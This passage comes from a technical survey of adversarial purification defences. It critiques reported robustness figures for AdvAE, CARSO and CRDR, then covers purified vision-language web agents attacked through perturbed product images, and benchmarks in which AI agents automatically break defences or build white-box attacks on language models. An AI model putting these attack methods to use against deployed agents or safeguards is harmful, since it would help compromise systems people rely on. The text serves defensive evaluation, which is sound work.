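The earlier linear example shows why this training helps. The purifier (x₁ − x₂, 0) undoes the oblivious attack perfectly but fails against a white-box attacker with a budget above 0.5. Training with end-to-end attacks at a budget of 0.6 would expose that weakness and push the purifier towards (x₁, 0), which withstands attacks with budgets up to 1.

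Li and colleagues call their purifier AdvAE. The table gives its white-box accuracy on 1,000 test images, next to that of the guided denoiser and of an adversarially trained classifier.

| Data and attack | AdvAE | Guided denoiser | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, 40-step PGD at 0.3 | 94.8% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 82.7% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
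| CIFAR-10, clean | 63.5% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 | 50.8% | 18.1% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD | 43.6% | 9.7% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The PGD results show that training a purifier against end-to-end attacks makes it much more robust than training it on precomputed attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, it greatly reduces accuracy on clean images, which was 89.2% for the undefended classifier. Adversarially training the classifier directly gave better accuracy than using the purifier, both on clean images and under PGD.

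The Carlini–Wagner rows are weaker evidence about robustness than they appear, because Li and colleagues state no limit on the size of the perturbations. The 82.7% and 93.0% on MNIST are therefore signs that the attack was failing, and the near-zero figures on CIFAR-10 do not show how large a perturbation the attacker needed. The PGD attack on CIFAR-10 used only ten steps, as in training, so a longer attack might lower the 43.6%.

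AdvAE's main advantage is that it can protect classifiers it was not trained with. Generating attacks during training typically multiplies the computation by 10 to 30, and a purifier that transfers doesn't need to be retrained for each classifier. On MNIST, Li and colleagues put the trained autoencoder in front of three other convolutional classifiers and attacked each new pair end to end. Accuracy under PGD was 88% to 91%. It was 71.8% with a classifier that had no convolutional layers, but rose to 85.4% when they trained the autoencoder with three different convolutional classifiers at once. They did not try this on CIFAR-10.

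### CARSO: a random purifier with a robust classifier

*Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification, and Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes CARSO, which adds a purifier to a classifier that has already gone through adversarial training. The purifier never receives the image itself. CARSO works in four steps:

1. The classifier processes the image, and the system records the activity of its internal layers.
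2. The decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder turns this record and a random code into a reconstruction of the image. It does this eight times, with a new code each time.
3. The same classifier computes logits for each reconstruction.
4. The system combines the eight sets of logits into one prediction.

The reasoning is that a small perturbation grows as it passes through the classifier, so the classifier's internal activity should reveal more about the attack than the image does. The purifier trains on both clean and attacked images and learns to recover the clean originals. The attacks used in training target only the classifier, as they did for the guided denoiser but not for AdvAE.

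If lᵢₐ is the logit for class i on reconstruction a, the combined probability is

Pᵢ = (1/Z) · Πₐ exp( exp( lᵢₐ ) )

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This rule picks the class with the largest sum of exp(lᵢₐ) over the eight reconstructions. The paper argues that it makes the prediction hard to overturn by attacking one reconstruction, but the formula does not guarantee this. A single reconstruction with a logit of 10 for a wrong class adds 22,026 to that class's sum. Seven reconstructions with a logit of 8 for the right class add only 20,867.

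CARSO is fully differentiable, and its designers attacked it end to end with the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences. This version runs two forms of PGD with different losses, for 100 steps with 20 random draws per step. The table compares CARSO at 8/255 with its classifier alone, which was attacked with the standard version of AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Classifier, clean | Classifier, attacked | CARSO, clean | CARSO, attacked |
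|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 86.86% | 76.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 68.06% | 66.65% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | 65.19% | 31.30% | 56.32% | 53.56% |

A separate PGD attack that averaged over random draws left accuracy at 76.89% on CIFAR-10, close to the AutoAttack result. Accuracy with the best diffusion purifier in the comparison fell from 78.12% to 66.41% when that purifier's designers switched to the PGD attack with averaging.

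The CIFAR-100 result is surprisingly good. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by 35 points when the classifier was used alone, but by only 1.4 points when it was part of CARSO. CARSO lost more on CIFAR-10, 10.7 points, even though that dataset has a tenth as many classes to confuse. A purifier trained on attacks against the classifier alone might be this robust, but an attack that wasn't working properly would produce the same numbers.

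The combination rule may be one reason the attacks fail. If the sums for two classes differ by hundreds or thousands, the softmax probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. The second AutoAttack loss should be less affected because it uses a ratio of logit differences. An attacker could avoid the problem by averaging the margin loss over the eight reconstructions before the system combines them.

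CARSO's designers checked for gradient masking by raising the perturbation budget to 0.95, which brought accuracy below 5% on all three datasets, so the attack did not fail completely. But 0.95 is nearly the full range of a colour value, and an attack with poor gradients could succeed there and still miss adversarial images at 8/255. Every result in the table comes from the designers' own attacks.

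### Realistic reconstructions

The compression study *Keep It Real* suggests a different source of protection. At its high-realism setting, the compressor CRDR generates plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what compression removed. The attack used 400 steps of white-box PGD on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with an ordinary ResNet50 as the classifier.

| Budget | Low realism | High realism |
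|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 2/255 | 19.60% | 36.92% |
| 4/255 | 7.68% | 19.22% |
| 8/255 | 1.52% | 6.46% |
| 16/255 | 0.26% | 1.30% |

Part of the gap comes from clean accuracy, which is 16 points higher with the realistic setting. But the realistic version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy at 4/255, 31% compared with 17% for the other version. MRIC, a second compressor with adjustable realism, showed the same pattern under a ten-step attack at 4/255, with accuracy of 39.00% at high realism and 26.68% at low.

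The researchers argue that gradient masking does not explain the difference. Accuracy falls almost to zero at large budgets, so the gradients do lead to adversarial images. At 4/255 and 8/255, attacks also worked better with true gradients than with substitutes from the identity function or a U-net. The standard deviation of the loss around attacked images was 0.334 at low realism and 0.316 at high realism, so greater realism did not make the loss more uneven.

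The last comparison suggests that realism adds no masking, but both versions may have some. For the classifier without a compressor, the standard deviation was 0.054, about a sixth as large. The argument from large budgets is also incomplete, because an attack that uses a roughly correct gradient may succeed with a large budget but miss the few adversarial images within a small one.

Experiments with repeated compression provide direct evidence of masking. When the purifier applied JPEG 50 times in a row, PGD through all 50 rounds left 67.92% accuracy at 8/255, while an attack that computed gradients through a single round left 7.10%. The effect was milder for repeated CRDR, where the strongest attack also used fewer rounds than the defence. *Keep It Real* concludes that CRDR still has some masking that standard PGD does not fully overcome.

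It is also unclear why realism would help. The researchers suggest that realistic output keeps the classifier's inputs similar to the images it was trained on, while the invented detail hides the perturbation. Liu and Wei tested a related idea on diffusion purifiers and found no consistent relationship between robustness and how closely purified attacked images, taken as a group, resembled clean ones. Their purifiers differ from CRDR, but the result gives reason to doubt that resemblance to natural images protects a classifier by itself.

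CRDR also failed to improve classifiers that were already robust. The researchers put it in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench and attacked each combination with white-box PGD. Accuracy fell for every model at every budget, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on clean images, 3.9 to 6.0 points at 4/255 and 5.1 to 7.8 points at 8/255. The researchers don't settle why. The compressor may discard features that these models rely on, or the models may have become too specialised in images that are either clean or carry PGD perturbations.

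Without CRDR, the 11 models kept 58% to 71% accuracy at 4/255. CRDR with an ordinary ResNet50 kept 35.88% under a ten-step attack, so adversarial training gives far more protection than CRDR to someone who can choose the classifier.

### Purifiers for AI agents that read web pages

A purifier is more attractive when the model it protects is hard to retrain, as with an AI agent built on a large vision-language model. Lin and colleagues tested one such agent, which chooses products, and it kept 57.5% accuracy when the attacker optimised through the four-step diffusion purifier.

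That purifier adds more noise to the regions it rates as important than to others. Raising the noise in the other regions by half increased accuracy under the end-to-end attack to 80.8%, but also increased the loss of clean accuracy from 3.0 to 5.3 points. A simpler purifier that adds uniform, moderate noise had 50.8% accuracy under the attack.

These attacks ran for 60 steps with exact gradients and two random draws per step. To see whether that was long enough, the team continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a 100-step restart. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% with the four-step purifier and from 95.0% to 80.0% with the uniform-noise purifier. The shorter attack had clearly not converged for the second purifier, although with so few pages the 95% interval for the drop runs from 2.5 to 30 points. Only the size of the drop is informative, because the starting figures are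 much higher than those on the full set of 60 pages, where each score is the worst result over several perturbations. The team did not run this check on the version that scored 80.8%.

A second check varied the budget on ten pages. Accuracy with the four-step purifier was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The lack of a drop between the first two budgets could mean that the attack was working poorly, but ten pages are too few to tell. The attacker also cannot alter the photo of the right product, so even a perfect attack might not bring accuracy to zero.

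The same experiments tested purifiers that estimate from the image how much noise to add. Against attackers unaware of the purifier, one of these, SSNI, kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level with the same effect on clean accuracy kept 75.0%. Attackers can influence a noise level estimated from the input, unlike a fixed one. Here the perturbations were smooth enough to look like ordinary content, so SSNI's estimate hardly rose on the attacked photos.

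Agents also need fine detail that a classifier can do without. Many diffusion purifiers first shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels. This lowered the agent's clean accuracy by 35.7 points on questions about text in photographs. Purifying the image in overlapping tiles at its original resolution, with a vote over 20 runs, lowered it by 4.0 points.

### When AI does the attacker's work

Several purifiers looked robust mainly because attacking them properly took weeks of work by an expert, who had to read the code, find the step that spoiled the gradient and write a replacement. Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether AI agents can do this work. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, taken from the original research code, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images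 that stay within a fixed limit on how much they may change. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

In the first results, from early 2025, the best agent on real code broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked in stages, which show where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
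| Run the defence in a standard form | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Succeed with a one-step attack | 13 |
| Succeed with an iterative attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had dealt with the defence's gradients. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. These failures reflect awkward software rather than robustness. The later failures had more to do with the defences themselves. The agents never found a fix when a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed in useless directions.

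In the version that Carlini and colleagues published later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. A group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. These scores probably understate what an attacker can now automate, because they come from 2025 models and agents have since become much better at long programming tasks.

AI agents have also begun to improve the attack algorithms themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), AI research agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Attacking purifiers is a different problem, but the same procedure applies because an agent can automatically measure each attempt's success and keep whatever works. *Claudini* describes this work as a step towards automatic testing of new defences.

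Computing exact gradients through a long diffusion purifier takes many minutes per image, no matter who writes the attack code. An attacker can sometimes avoid this computation by reusing perturbations made for another purifier. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on one short diffusion purifier, with a limit of 4/255, and these succeeded against other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, without any access to those purifiers. All the systems shared the same classifier, which makes transfer easier. Even so, a defender who keeps the purifier secret, or picks one at random from several, may gain little if a public purifier has similar weaknesses.

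Automation threatens some defences more than others. A purifier whose protection depends on a missing derivative or badly documented code loses that protection once an agent can do the missing work. A certified system keeps its guarantee within the certified radius, because the proof rules out any successful perturbation there, however much work the attacker does. AdvAE, CARSO and CRDR lie between these cases. Their reported accuracies could survive thousands of automated attempts, or they could drop as CLIPure's did when a later team restored the missing part of the gradient.

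Defenders can use the same agents to test a purifier before publishing it. In the early 2025 tests, a run cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a designer could afford hundreds of attempts. A successful attack would reveal a real weakness, but a failed one is informative only if the agent got the purifier running and had working gradients.
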